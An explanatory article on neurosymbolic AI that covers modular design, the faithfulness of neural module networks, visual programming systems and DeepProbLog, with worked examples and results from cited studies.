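# Building AI from learned parts, symbolic reasoning and ordinary software, so that it can be steered and understood

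## What is combined, and what it is meant to achieve

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with programs that work on explicit symbols by stated rules. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts as symbolic, for example, a list of logical rules or a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions). Some researchers and companies also follow the software engineering practice of dividing a system into parts and specifying in advance what may pass between them. They hope this will let people steer the AI, meaning change its behaviour in the way they intend, and trace its answers back to reasons.

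Symbolic reasoning and neural networks have each been in favour at different times. Early AI researchers such as John McCarthy wanted to write common-sense knowledge down in logic and have a program reason from it. According to *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), by Belle and Marcus, two advocates of the combined approach, this was difficult because nobody has complete knowledge of a real domain, few statements about the world hold without exception, and pure logic handles images and sound badly. Probabilistic logics and Bayesian networks (graphs of variables linked by probabilities) helped with the exceptions. Then, in the early 2010s, neural networks pulled far ahead of symbolic systems, according to Scientific American, and academic interest in combining the two rose steeply from about 2021. By then a smaller community had worked on the combination for twenty years, according to *Neurosymbolic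 AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020). Some commercial products now combine the two as well. Belle and Marcus count a language model that passes code to an interpreter as neurosymbolic, though they note a dispute over whether a Python interpreter qualifies in the same way as a logic solver.

### Trained networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training means repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error in its output and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. In end-to-end training, engineers adjust all of a system's learned parts together, using only the error in the final answer. Because the network learns from examples, nobody has to describe what a handwritten 7 looks like. Learning this way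 works best where examples are plentiful and rules are hard to state, as with pictures, speech and ordinary language.

A neural network also leaves nothing written down that a person could look up. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb trace the problem to how each kind of system represents a concept. In a symbolic program, the concept "meal" has an identifier, a name at a known place, while in a network it is typically a vector, a list of unlabeled numbers. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023) points out that networks may have millions or billions of parameters (the weights), so no human can follow the individual steps to a prediction.

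Belle and Marcus also object that networks need a great deal of data, do not easily incorporate what experts already know, and do worse on inputs unlike their training data. Their claim that language models reason unreliably has held up least well, because it rests partly on tests from 2022. Their point about guarantees is stronger. A network assigns probabilities to possible outputs, some of which may break a known constraint. Improving the network makes such outputs rarer but cannot guarantee that they never occur.

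### Symbolic reasoning

Symbolic reasoning derives new statements from given ones by rules that refer to their form. DeLong and colleagues give a small example in the style of logic programming. The program holds two facts, likes(alice, bob) and likes(bob, alice), and one rule:

friends(X, Y) ← likes(X, Y) ∧ likes(Y, X)

X and Y are variables, the arrow means "if", and ∧ means "and". Substituting alice for X and bob for Y turns the right-hand side into likes(alice, bob) ∧ likes(bob, alice). Both statements are among the facts, so the left-hand side, friends(alice, bob), also holds. If either fact is missing, the program cannot derive the conclusion.

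The rule works for any pair of names, including names its writer never thought of. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb make the same point about arithmetic. A network may learn from images to add two handwritten digits, but once people know that the task is addition, they would rather use a symbolic program, because it is exact for numbers of any size.

Symbolic reasoning requires someone to supply the facts and rules, or a method for finding them, and it is not obvious where to start with raw perceptual data. Belle and Marcus give the example of a 16-by-16 black-and-white image, whose 256 pixels have 2^256 possible states, far too many for anyone to write rules about one by one. Rules can include some uncertainty. For example, DeLong and colleagues show a rule that gives a drivable object with four wheels a 0.75 probability of being a car. But they report that on large collections of facts, rule-based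 methods often have trouble scaling and do not always predict as well as learned ones.

### Components and interfaces

Programs grow too large for one person to keep in mind, so software engineers divide them into components. A component is a part of a system with its own job, and it can be a trained network, a rule engine or ordinary code. An interface is the agreed form of what one component passes to another.

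*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) examines how to divide a program into parts, or modules. People expected three benefits from modules: separate groups could build them with little communication, a drastic change to one would not require changes to the others, and a reader could study the system one module at a time. Parnas showed that these benefits depend on how the programmer divides the system. His example was a program that indexes lines of text. It forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then sorts all the shifts alphabetically. "Pride and Prejudice" also yields "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

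The usual division follows the order of processing, with one module each for reading, shifting, sorting and printing, and a fifth to run them in turn. Each works directly on tables that earlier modules left in memory. Parnas preferred a division in which every module hides one design decision from the others, a principle called information hiding. Only one module depends on how the program stores its lines, and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word. If the programmer stops packing four characters into each memory cell, every module has to change under the usual division, but only one under Parnas's.

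Both divisions can produce an identical running program, but they differ in how easily people can change and understand it. Parnas wrote that he was making a subjective judgement when he called his version easier to understand. He also found a fault in his own design. The shifting module's interface specified a fixed output order, which was more than the other modules needed and ruled out some sensible ways of building the module. Even a tidy interface can reveal too much, and this warning applies to AI, where designers commonly divide a system into perceiving, reasoning and deciding. That division follows the order of processing, and a clean diagram of it is poor evidence that a change to one part won't require changes to the others.

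A model is a trained network by itself, while a system is everything that runs when someone uses it, including the model and the code, databases, rules and checks around it. Some engineers call a system of several model calls and tools a compound AI system. Brooker (2025), an engineer, gives the example of a language model counting the letter r in a string by writing a short Python function for the computer to run. He claims that such systems do things language models alone never will, which is a bold forecast. His other claim, that the combination is often far cheaper and quicker, is easier to accept for a job like counting letters.

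The other distinction is between modular systems, which run in separate steps, and composable ones, whose components people can safely replace or recombine while the interfaces stay the same. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, argue that much software built on language models is modular but not composable. An engineer can inspect the text after every step in a chain of prompts, but the requirements on that text are often contained in the wording of the prompts, and nobody can predict which later steps a new wording will disrupt. This dependence, where changing one component alters how well another works, is called entanglement. It also arises inside a network trained end to end, because training fits all the parts to one another.

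### A receipt, a rule and a manager

Imagine a firm that pays back its employees' expenses. An employee photographs a restaurant receipt, and a trained network turns the picture into two values: "meal, 84 euros". A rule engine holds the firm's policy that meals over 75 euros need approval:

needs_approval(C) ← category(C, meal) ∧ amount(C, A) ∧ A > 75

For this claim the category is "meal" and A is 84. Since 84 is greater than 75, the rule applies, and a few lines of ordinary code send the claim to a manager. The pair "meal, 84 euros" is an intermediate result, something one component passes to the next before the system produces its answer.

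To steer the system, a person changes the 75 in the rule to 100. The same claim now goes through without the manager. Anyone can see from the rule, without running a test, that the change affects only meals for which the network outputs more than 75 and at most 100 euros. If the firm had instead trained a single network on old claims and the decisions about them, the limit would be encoded somewhere in the weights. Changing it would probably take new examples and another round of training, followed by checks on every kind of claim. Schuler and colleagues argue for keeping rules outside the model using a similar case, an office assistant whose approval rules change.

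The system's explanation of its decision consists of only the two values and the rule, so an employee who disagrees can say which of them is wrong.

Suppose the network misreads an 84 on the receipt as 34. The rule engine correctly finds that 34 is below the limit of 75, so the firm pays without approval. The explanation is now "meal, 34 euros, limit 75", which accurately describes what the system did. An auditor who has only the log would miss the mistake, though a colleague with the receipt would spot it at once. Misreading the 84 as 94 is harder to catch, because the claim goes to the manager either way. The error may come to light only when the firm raises the limit to 90 and a claim that should now pass still goes to the manager.

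The interface is part of the problem. The network computes a probability for each possible reading, but the interface keeps only the most likely one, so the rule engine handles a near-guess the same way as a clear reading. If the interface also passed on a confidence value, the system could send doubtful receipts to a person.

Replacing the network is riskier than editing the limit. A newer network might read digits better but label the receipt "restaurant" where the old one put "meal". Both fields would still have the right format, but the rule would no longer match any claim, so the manager would not be told of any, and the log would show no error. For the parts to be composable, the interface has to specify what the values mean as well as their format.

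### Other ways of joining networks and symbols

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, sorted the combinations into six types in a 2020 lecture, and several surveys have built on his list. Type 1 is an ordinary network whose input and output happen to be symbols, as in translation. In type 2, a symbolic program is in charge and calls a network for estimates. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give the example of AlphaGo, which uses a network's estimates to search through possible moves in the game of Go. In type 3, a network and a symbolic component do complementary jobs and exchange results, like the receipt reader and its rule. In type 4, symbolic knowledge goes into the network's training data. In type 5, training adds a penalty to the measured error whenever the output breaks a logical rule. Type 6 is a network that itself performs full symbolic reasoning, and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb knew of no complete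 example in 2020. Surveys define the types differently. DeLong and colleagues describe type 5 as rules that give the network its structure. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cognitive AI Systems*, drop type 1 and place most systems in the group where a network and a symbolic component divide the work. For language models and rules alone, *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) lists thirteen ways to combine them.

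How easily the system can be steered depends mostly on whether the rule still exists as a rule when the system runs. In the receipt system it does, so a clerk can edit it. If the firm had instead used the rule as a penalty in training, the limit of 75 would be spread across the network's weights, and changing it would require retraining. Belle and Marcus warn that a network trained this way may not obey the rule anyway.

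### Four claims

The receipt system makes composition look attractive, and the reasons come to four claims about systems built in this way:

1. The parts exchange results that a person can read.
2. Those results are faithful, meaning that they report what the system computed and used.
3. A change to a part or a rule has its intended effect and no other.
4. The system stays capable enough for people to want to use it.

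The eight cases that follow are tests of these claims, each on a different kind of system.

Readable results are the easiest to obtain, because a designer can simply require them. Faithfulness is harder to ensure, and a faithful result can still be wrong. When the network outputs 34 for a receipt of 84 euros, the record is faithful because the system did use 34, but it is wrong about the receipt. The result could be unfaithful if the firm trained the receipt network only on whether past claims went to a manager, never on the amounts. The network could then learn to output 84 for anything that looks like an expensive restaurant and 34 for everything else. Its decisions might be mostly correct, but the field marked "amount" would no longer contain an amount. Belle and Marcus acknowledge evidence that networks can learn properties other than the intended ones, and call this a present concern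 for the field. Schuler and colleagues, who would have every system record its intermediate decisions, list as an open question how to keep such records faithful as models and rules change.

The claim about changes holds fully for the limit of 75 euros, because the rule is visible and easy to reason about. It fails for the network that wrote "restaurant", because the workings of a learned component can't be read in the same way, and its replacement may differ from it in ways that the interface doesn't specify.

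The case for end-to-end training is strongest on capability. Schuler and colleagues concede that it can perform better because it exploits the dependence between parts that a composable design tries to limit. A designer who insists on readable interfaces may therefore give up some accuracy. Speed can suffer too. Wan and colleagues timed three neurosymbolic systems on a single machine and found that the symbolic work took 45, 52 and 92 per cent of the running time. The last figure is for a program that solves visual puzzles, which cannot search for the rule behind a puzzle until its network has finished. Going from a 2×2 to a 3×3 task made it about five times slower. The added time depends heavily on how much reasoning the symbolic part has to do, since checking one number against a limit takes almost no time.

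Even people who work on such systems do not regard the argument as settled. According to the summary of *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a Vanderbilt University research project, the promised improvements in engineering effort, verifiability, performance and safety should hold for engineered systems, but no convincing examples at scale have yet demonstrated them.

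## Neural module networks: do the parts do what their names say?

A neural module network answers each question with a small program whose instructions are neural networks. Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced the design in the mid-2010s for questions about images. The networks, called modules, have names such as "find" and "count", and each passes a readable result to the next. The names make the design easy to test. If "find" should return the dogs in a picture, people can mark the dogs by hand and compare their marks with the module's output.

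### From a sentence to a program

One common task is to decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The computer works from the innermost brackets outwards. It counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the two numbers. Usually a component called a parser writes the program, and another runs it.

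In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) built a neural module network on top of LXMERT, a network that processes pictures and sentences together. An object detector first draws 36 boxes in each photograph, each around a possible object. LXMERT turns every box and every word into a vector, and the modules work on those vectors.

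| Module | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| find[dogs] | the word "dogs" and the boxes | for each box, a probability that it contains a dog |
| filter[black] | the probabilities from find, the word "black" and the boxes | the same probabilities, each multiplied by a score for "black" |
| relocate[tongue] | probabilities for some objects, the word "tongue" and the boxes | probabilities for connected objects, such as the dogs' tongues |
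| with-relation | two sets of probabilities, a relation and the boxes | probabilities for the objects in the first set that have this relation to the second |
| count | probabilities, and in one version the boxes as well | a number |
| equal | two numbers | the probability that they are the same |

Suppose the photographs show one black dog and one brown dog. The find module should give both dogs a probability near 1 and everything else a probability near 0. The filter module should then bring the brown dog down to near 0, so the counts come to about 2 and 1. The equal module has no weights to train. It treats each count as a set of probabilities over whole numbers, and adds up the cases in which the two agree:

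P(equal) = Σₖ P(first count = k) × P(second count = k)

For counts near 2 and 1 this sum is small, and the program answers "False".

Each training example consists of photographs, a sentence and the right answer, "True" or "False". The examples don't mark where the dogs are. Training is end to end, so the modules learn only from errors in the final answer. If find misses the black dog, the counts are 1 and 0 instead of 2 and 1, but the answer is still "False", so there is no error from which find could learn. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings that still gives right answers in training. Some of these mistakes will cause wrong answers on other sentences, but training can also fix those answers by adjusting a different module to compensate.

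### Comparing the outputs with hand-drawn boxes

Before 2020, researchers mostly judged modules by looking at a few examples. Subramanian and colleagues had experts draw the correct boxes for every relevant module in 536 examples from NLVR2, a collection of sentences about pairs of photographs. The researchers gave the network correct programs, so a parser's mistakes could not affect the result.

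A module chose a box if it gave the box a probability above 0.5. The choice was correct if the box overlapped a hand-drawn one well enough, meaning that the area the two shared was more than half of the area they covered together. Precision is the share of chosen boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of hand-drawn boxes that the module found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

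F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. A module that chose every box would have a recall of 1, but if only one box in twenty were correct, its F1 would be about 0.1. The researchers calculated F1 for each example and averaged the results. Even perfect modules could reach only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
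| LXMERT without modules | 71.7 | – |
| Flexible counting | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counting by plain addition | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Counting that allows for overlaps | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with isolated words | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, with supervised outputs | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular version was therefore the least faithful. In one of its examples, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three. Someone reading that program would have believed that the system found three objects and counted them. The most faithful version was 2.5 percentage points less accurate, and its faithfulness score was a little over halfway to the ceiling.

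The scores depend on the method of averaging. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled the boxes from all examples before calculating F1, the two versions scored 0.11 and 0.38, with a ceiling of 0.77. When they scored each use of a module separately, the two versions scored 0.39 and 0.55, with a ceiling of 0.92. The gap between the versions was statistically significant with both methods, so the ranking is more reliable than any single score.

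F1 also doesn't separate unfaithful outputs from outputs that are just wrong. In the most faithful version, the find module scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the data, and 0.05 on safety pins, which are rare. It may be bad at recognising safety pins because it was trained on so few, much as the receipt reader misread an 84 as a 34. The low score shows that a reader can't trust the module's output, but it doesn't show that another module was locating the safety pins instead.

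### How one module takes over another's work

Comparing the counting modules gives better evidence of that. The flexible version of the count module took the visual features of the boxes, which describe what is in the picture, weighted them by the probabilities from the module before it, and passed them through several trained layers. Training could therefore teach the count module to recognise dogs as well as count them, and the find module received little useful correction. This is a form of leakage, in which information reaches the answer through an intermediate result without being part of that result's stated meaning.

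A count module that only adds up probabilities cannot do this. It has no weights, so when the total is wrong, training has to change find or filter. With this module, faithfulness rose from 0.11 to 0.28. But plain addition counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5 per cent each add up to one dog even if the image contains none. The third version learns to discount overlapping and doubtful boxes, and it recovered some of the lost accuracy at the same level of faithfulness. It has fewer than 300 weights and never receives the visual features.

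The words cause a similar problem. LXMERT computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so in filter[red](find[car]) the vector for "car" may also contain the information that the car is red. The find module can then return only the red cars, so that filter has no effect. In one NLVR2 example, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in the picture. The sentence mentioned eating, and Subramanian and colleagues suspect that the module was looking for llamas that were eating. When they blanked out the other words before computing the vector, the module found the llamas. Across all examples this raised the score to 0.33, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points, probably because the rest of the sentence often helps to identify an object.

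Both remedies narrow a module's interface, so the count module no longer receives the picture and the find module no longer receives the rest of the sentence. Parnas's warning about interfaces that reveal too much matters more here than in ordinary software, because training will lead a module to use any extra information that reduces the error.

The remaining remedy is to train the modules directly on what they should output. The researchers first trained find and filter on questions from GQA, another dataset, for which people had already recorded where the objects were. This training penalised errors in the final answer, as well as low probabilities for boxes that closely matched the right object and high probabilities for boxes that barely touched it. The network then learned the NLVR2 task from final answers alone, as before. Faithfulness rose from 0.28 to 0.36 and accuracy stayed at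 69.6 per cent.

These remedies have drawbacks even when accuracy holds up. According to *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of such systems, designers must either restrict the modules, which limits what they can learn, or pay people to label more data. The review also describes a module network for outlining objects in images, in which most modules did their intended jobs but one had become a preprocessing step for the others.

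### The same test on text

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on DROP, whose questions about written passages often require arithmetic. Here the modules return probabilities over the words or numbers in a passage, and a parser has to write the program. The researchers marked the right words for 215 questions. They scored each module by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right words, summed over the phrases it should have selected, so lower scores are better. A module that puts all its probability on a single correct phrase scores 0, and one that puts half there scores about 0.7.

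One module, extract-answer, bypassed the program and predicted the answer directly from the question and the passage, which is useful for questions that the other modules can't express. In networks trained without example programs, including extract-answer raised the answer score (also an F1, measuring how far the predicted answer overlaps with the right one) from 60.8 to 63.5, but worsened the faithfulness score from 6.9 to 9.5. This black box also affected questions that it did not answer, because each time the parser chose it in training, the readable modules weren't trained on that question, while the language network underneath learned to do the reasoning internally.

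Removing a useful module can also make the remaining ones less faithful to their names. To find the longest touchdown in a football report, the program collects the touchdowns with `find` and then picks the largest number with `find-max-num`. Without `find-max-num`, `find` has to select the longest touchdown itself, so its name no longer describes its job. Removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened the faithfulness score from 6.5 to 8.4 (lower is better) and reduced the answer score from 65.7 to 63.8.

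Direct supervision worked better on text than on images. The researchers used simple rules to guess which numbers and dates the modules should return, and trained the modules on those guesses. The faithfulness score improved from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), while the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Making the parts readable therefore doesn't always make the answers worse.

### Faithful modules on unfamiliar questions

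People often expect a system to handle new combinations of its parts better when each part does its proper job. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on text by training on questions that ask for a maximum or use "greater than", then testing on questions that ask for a minimum or use "less than". Supervising the modules raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. This makes sense, because a module that returns all the relevant numbers helps find the smallest as well as the largest, while a module that had learned to return only the largest would be useless for the new questions.

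They found no such benefit on images. They tested longer programs than those in training, programs with more filters, and combinations of modules that had not appeared together in training. The least faithful version tended to do best. Even the most faithful version in this test had an F1 of only 0.47, so we can infer little about how nearly perfect modules would behave. The experiment does show that a modest gain in faithfulness does not necessarily improve generalisation.

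### Programs that call ready-made vision models

Researchers later avoided training the modules together by having a language model write a program that calls vision models other people had already trained for separate purposes. VisProg (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022, *Visual Programming*) and ViperGPT (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023, *ViperGPT*) made this design well known. In VisProg, the language model writes a list of simple steps, imitating examples in its prompt, while in ViperGPT it writes ordinary Python, with loops, conditions and arithmetic.

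The ViperGPT prompt describes each available function, including its inputs, outputs and a few examples of its use, but omits its code. One function finds objects, another checks whether an object has some property, and others estimate depth or answer a simple question about part of a picture. When asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, ViperGPT wrote a program that found 8 muffins and 2 children, divided 8 by 2 and returned 4. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) gives an example of a program for counting black cats, which is similar to the one for the dogs. The cat program finds all the cats, keeps those that pass a check for "black" and counts them.

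Surís and colleagues wrote that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". That claim is partly justified. Python's length function can't learn to recognise cats, and the detector receives only the word "cat", so neither of the problems that Subramanian and colleagues identified can arise in this program. The answer also depends on the list. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the list contains the right cats, and nothing forces the language model to break a question into steps.

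The second gap matters because one of ViperGPT's functions calls BLIP-2, a vision-language model that can answer whole questions about a picture by itself. On GQA, Surís and colleagues reported 48.1 per cent accuracy for ViperGPT and 44.7 per cent for BLIP-2 alone, but they chose a different set of modules for each task. When Khandelwal and colleagues supplied the full set every time, ViperGPT went from leading their own runs of BLIP-2 by an average of 8.7 points to trailing by 0.8. With BLIP-2 as the only module, the system kept 95 per cent of its performance on questions with free-form answers, and many of its programs just passed the question to BLIP-2 in a single step. Such a program is faithful and readable, but it explains almost nothing. BLIP-2 has the same role here as extract-answer did on text. Some systems also pass the question to an end-to-end model whenever the generated code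 fails to run, as *PropTest* (2024) notes, and in those cases the answer doesn't come from a program at all.

Readable steps help people find faults and steer the system. Gupta and Kembhavi read through VisProg's steps for about 100 samples of each task and found that wrong programs were the main cause of error on GQA, affecting 16 per cent of samples. Users could also read the steps and reword their instructions, for example by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". This kind of steering requires the user to notice the faulty step first.

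### Are the intermediate results right?

Later checks traced more of the errors to the vision models. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) examined 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets and found very few wrong programs. Most errors came from the models that the programs called. In one case, the question was whether a picture contained a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program correctly located both objects and queried the vision model about each in turn. For the laptop, the model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 when the right answer was "yes", which made the final answer wrong. A reader can locate this error by checking the steps against the picture.

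Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, found the same weakness in ViperGPT by keeping each task's rule fixed while increasing the number of objects in the picture. ViperGPT's programs were correct, but its detector often failed on handwritten digits. On an addition task, its accuracy fell from 19.7 per cent with three digits to 0.04 per cent with seven. On a task about coloured shapes, which the detector handled well, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 84.7 per cent. A vision-language model trained end to end on three shapes dropped from nearly 100 per cent to 58 per cent with seven. The modular design therefore generalised better where its parts worked.

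Chen and colleagues also built a system in which a vision-language model lists the objects and a fixed logic circuit applies the rule. With seven shapes, it answered 92.2 per cent of the questions correctly but recognised the objects with only 62.4 per cent accuracy. Since the circuit makes no mistakes, the system must have answered correctly for roughly 30 of every 100 images while misreading at least one object. The question was whether all objects of the same shape had the same colour, and many misreadings don't change the answer. A high score on yes-or-no questions is therefore weak evidence that the steps are right.

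Programs can also be wrong in the same unnoticed way. *Visual Program Distillation with Template-Based Augmentation* (2024) cites the ViUniT project, which found a 36 per cent difference between how often visual programs were correct and how often their answers were correct. One response is to test programs before relying on them. *VisualCoding* (2026) describes a system that stores visual programs it has tested on training examples, each with a rule for which inputs it suits. The system returns a program's answer only if the output is valid and the new question fits that rule.

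### Models that zoom in on their own evidence

More recent systems combine the parts into a single model again. A vision-language model selects a region of a picture, calls a tool to crop and enlarge it, and continues reasoning with the result. The crop is now the intermediate result. Researchers train such models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the main reward is usually for a correct final answer.

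Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, examined the correct answers of two such models on V*, a benchmark about small objects in large pictures. They used GPT-4o to judge whether any of the crops showed the object in question. At least one crop did so for only 57 per cent of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43 per cent of Pixel-Reasoner's. According to *FaithEyes* (2026), giving the model an extra reward for calling a tool makes the calls more frequent but the crops no more useful. Hou and colleagues instead rewarded each crop that showed relevant evidence. Their model, CodeV, produced useful crops 1.3 to 2 times as often as other models that used the tool, with similar or better accuracy.

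Even when a crop is useful, the model may ignore it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested this by replacing each model's first crop with either one centred on the right object or a random one that did not show it, and then reading the model's next step. Given a crop without the object, DeepEyes still described the object as visible 98.8 per cent of the time. CodeV had the opposite fault and denied seeing the object 87.9 per cent of the time when the crop clearly contained it. Training had taught CodeV to crop the right place but not to read the result. A designer who supervises one intermediate result therefore can't assume that the next step will use it.

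The tool also added little to these models' accuracy. DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV used it on more than 94 per cent of questions, but gained at most 3 points from it and sometimes lost accuracy. Zhao and colleagues retrained DeepEyes to see how this happened. During training, its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent, so it needed the crops less. The rate at which it described absent objects as visible also rose, from 51.7 to 100 per cent.

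To fix this, they kept only the questions that the current model, at each stage of training, answered noticeably better with the right crop than with the whole picture alone. They also added a reward for answering without the tool when it wasn't needed. The resulting model correctly recognised whether the object was in the crop 94.5 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on V* was 90.1 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for the model they started from. When it chose its own crops, it still described the object as visible in 18.2 per cent of the crops that missed it.

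Few researchers measure intermediate results this closely. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that combine images and code, reports that most evaluations of such visual operations remain indirect. It says the field still needs tests that check whether an operation brings out evidence for the answer, not just whether it runs.

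## DeepProbLog: logic rules on top of learned perception

The count module in a neural module network could learn to recognise dogs because it had trainable weights. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) prevents this for the whole reasoning step by having a person write the reasoning as a logic program. Training cannot change the program's rules, and neural networks supply only the basic facts. The system extends ProbLog, an existing language for logic programs with uncertain facts.

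### Facts with probabilities

A well-known ProbLog example is about a burglar alarm:

```
0.1 :: burglary
0.2 :: earthquake
0.5 :: hears_alarm(mary)
alarm ← burglary
alarm ← earthquake
calls(mary) ← alarm ∧ hears_alarm(mary)
```

The number in front of a fact is the probability that it is true, and the facts are independent. The three facts can be true or false in eight combinations, called possible worlds. The probability that Mary calls is the total probability of the worlds in which the rules make her call. The alarm goes off if there is a burglary or an earthquake, so its probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Mary hears it half the time, so the probability that she calls is 0.14.

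In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply these numbers. For a picture of a handwritten digit, the network outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, and the program uses them as the probabilities of digit(X, 0), digit(X, 1) and so on up to digit(X, 9). One rule then defines addition for two pictures X and Y:

addition(X, Y, Z) ← digit(X, A) ∧ digit(Y, B) ∧ Z = A + B

Suppose the network gives the first picture a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2. For the second picture, it gives 0.3 for a 1 and 0.7 for a 2. There are four possible readings:

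| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 4 |

Two of the readings add up to 3, so P(sum = 3) = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Here the rule receives every reading with its probability, whereas the receipt reader passed on only its most likely one. An uncertain reading therefore affects the result differently from a clear one.

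### How the answer trains the network

The training examples consist of two pictures and their sum. Nobody labels the digits themselves. If the label is 3, training tries to raise P(sum = 3) from 0.62 towards 1. Write a for the probability that the first picture is a 1, and leave the second picture as it is:

P(sum = 3) = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

P(sum = 3) rises with a, from 0.62 at a = 0.8 to 0.66 at a = 0.9, so training pushes the network towards classifying the first picture as a 1. The same calculation for the second picture gives 0.2 + 0.6b, where b is the probability that it is a 2. Training therefore pushes the network towards classifying the second picture as a 2, and more strongly, because its prediction for that picture was less certain.

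To do this for any program, DeepProbLog stores each probability's value and how much it would change with each number it depends on. It combines these through the logic using the ordinary rules for differentiating sums and products. The network passes only its outputs to the logic program, which passes back only how each output should change. Manhaeve and colleagues describe each side as a black box to the other.

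An example game in the DeepProbLog paper shows how this spreads the correction. The player flips two coins, draws a ball and wins if either coin shows heads or the ball is red. The network gives the first coin a 0.9 probability of heads and the second 0.2, and the program currently sets the probability of a red ball to 0.5. The probability of winning is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. It changes by 0.4 per unit change in the first coin's probability of heads, 0.05 for the second coin's and 0.08 for the probability of a red ball. If the player in fact lost, training mostly corrects the network's reading of the first coin.

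The direction of the push depends on the probabilities the network already assigns. Suppose it had instead given 0.8 to a 2 in the first picture and 0.7 to a 1 in the second. P(sum = 3) would again be 0.62, but the same label would now push the network towards reading the first picture as a 2. One sum can't show which reading is right, so the network needs other examples, and whether those are enough depends on the rule.

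### The original results

Manhaeve and colleagues first compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that sorted pairs of pictures into the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog scored higher and needed far fewer training steps. They then changed the program so that it read a row of pictures as a multi-digit number. The system could add three-digit numbers after training only on single digits, though somewhat less accurately because mistakes on individual digits accumulate. The ordinary network could not handle inputs of varying length. This is a strong form of steering, because a few new lines of logic gave the system a new ability without retraining.

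In another test, a program sorted lists by comparing neighbouring numbers, and a network had to learn when to swap them. After training on lists of four numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 without error. Differentiable Forth, an earlier system that also uses networks to fill gaps in a program, scored 20.65 per cent after the same training, although it scored 100 per cent when trained on lists of two or three.

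These were small problems even in 2018. The digit network had about 44,000 weights, and handwritten digits are easy to recognise. The comparison was also uneven, because the image network had to learn addition from examples while DeepProbLog received it as a rule. DeepProbLog is designed to use such rules, but this means the results apply to tasks for which somebody can write down the correct rule.

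### Why exact reasoning becomes expensive

Two pictures of digits have 100 possible readings. Adding two three-digit numbers involves six pictures and a million readings, and adding one more digit to each number multiplies the total by 100. DeepProbLog usually avoids going through the readings one by one. It finds the facts and rules that bear on the question, writes them as a logical formula, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Finally, it puts the probabilities in at the bottom of the circuit and reads the answer at the top. The circuit calculates shared parts only once. In the alarm example, it would calculate the alarm's probability of 0.28 once and use it for both Mary and a second neighbour.

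For some formulas, no one knows how to find a small circuit. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out in their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) that the underlying task is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient general method is known. DeepProbLog's training time already rose in the sorting experiment, from 11 seconds on lists of two numbers to 245 seconds on lists of six.

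Newer systems mostly approximate the sum. One of them, A-NeSI, trains another model to estimate the result of the reasoning. Van Krieken (2024) presents it as a scalable method in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* and tests it on adding long numbers, checking sudoku puzzles from pictures and planning paths on maps. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) focuses on the formula DeepProbLog writes out, which lists the alternatives that would make an answer true, joined by "or". The paper describes how an oracle, a procedure that answers questions about the logic, can guide the reasoning in DeepProbLog-style programs.

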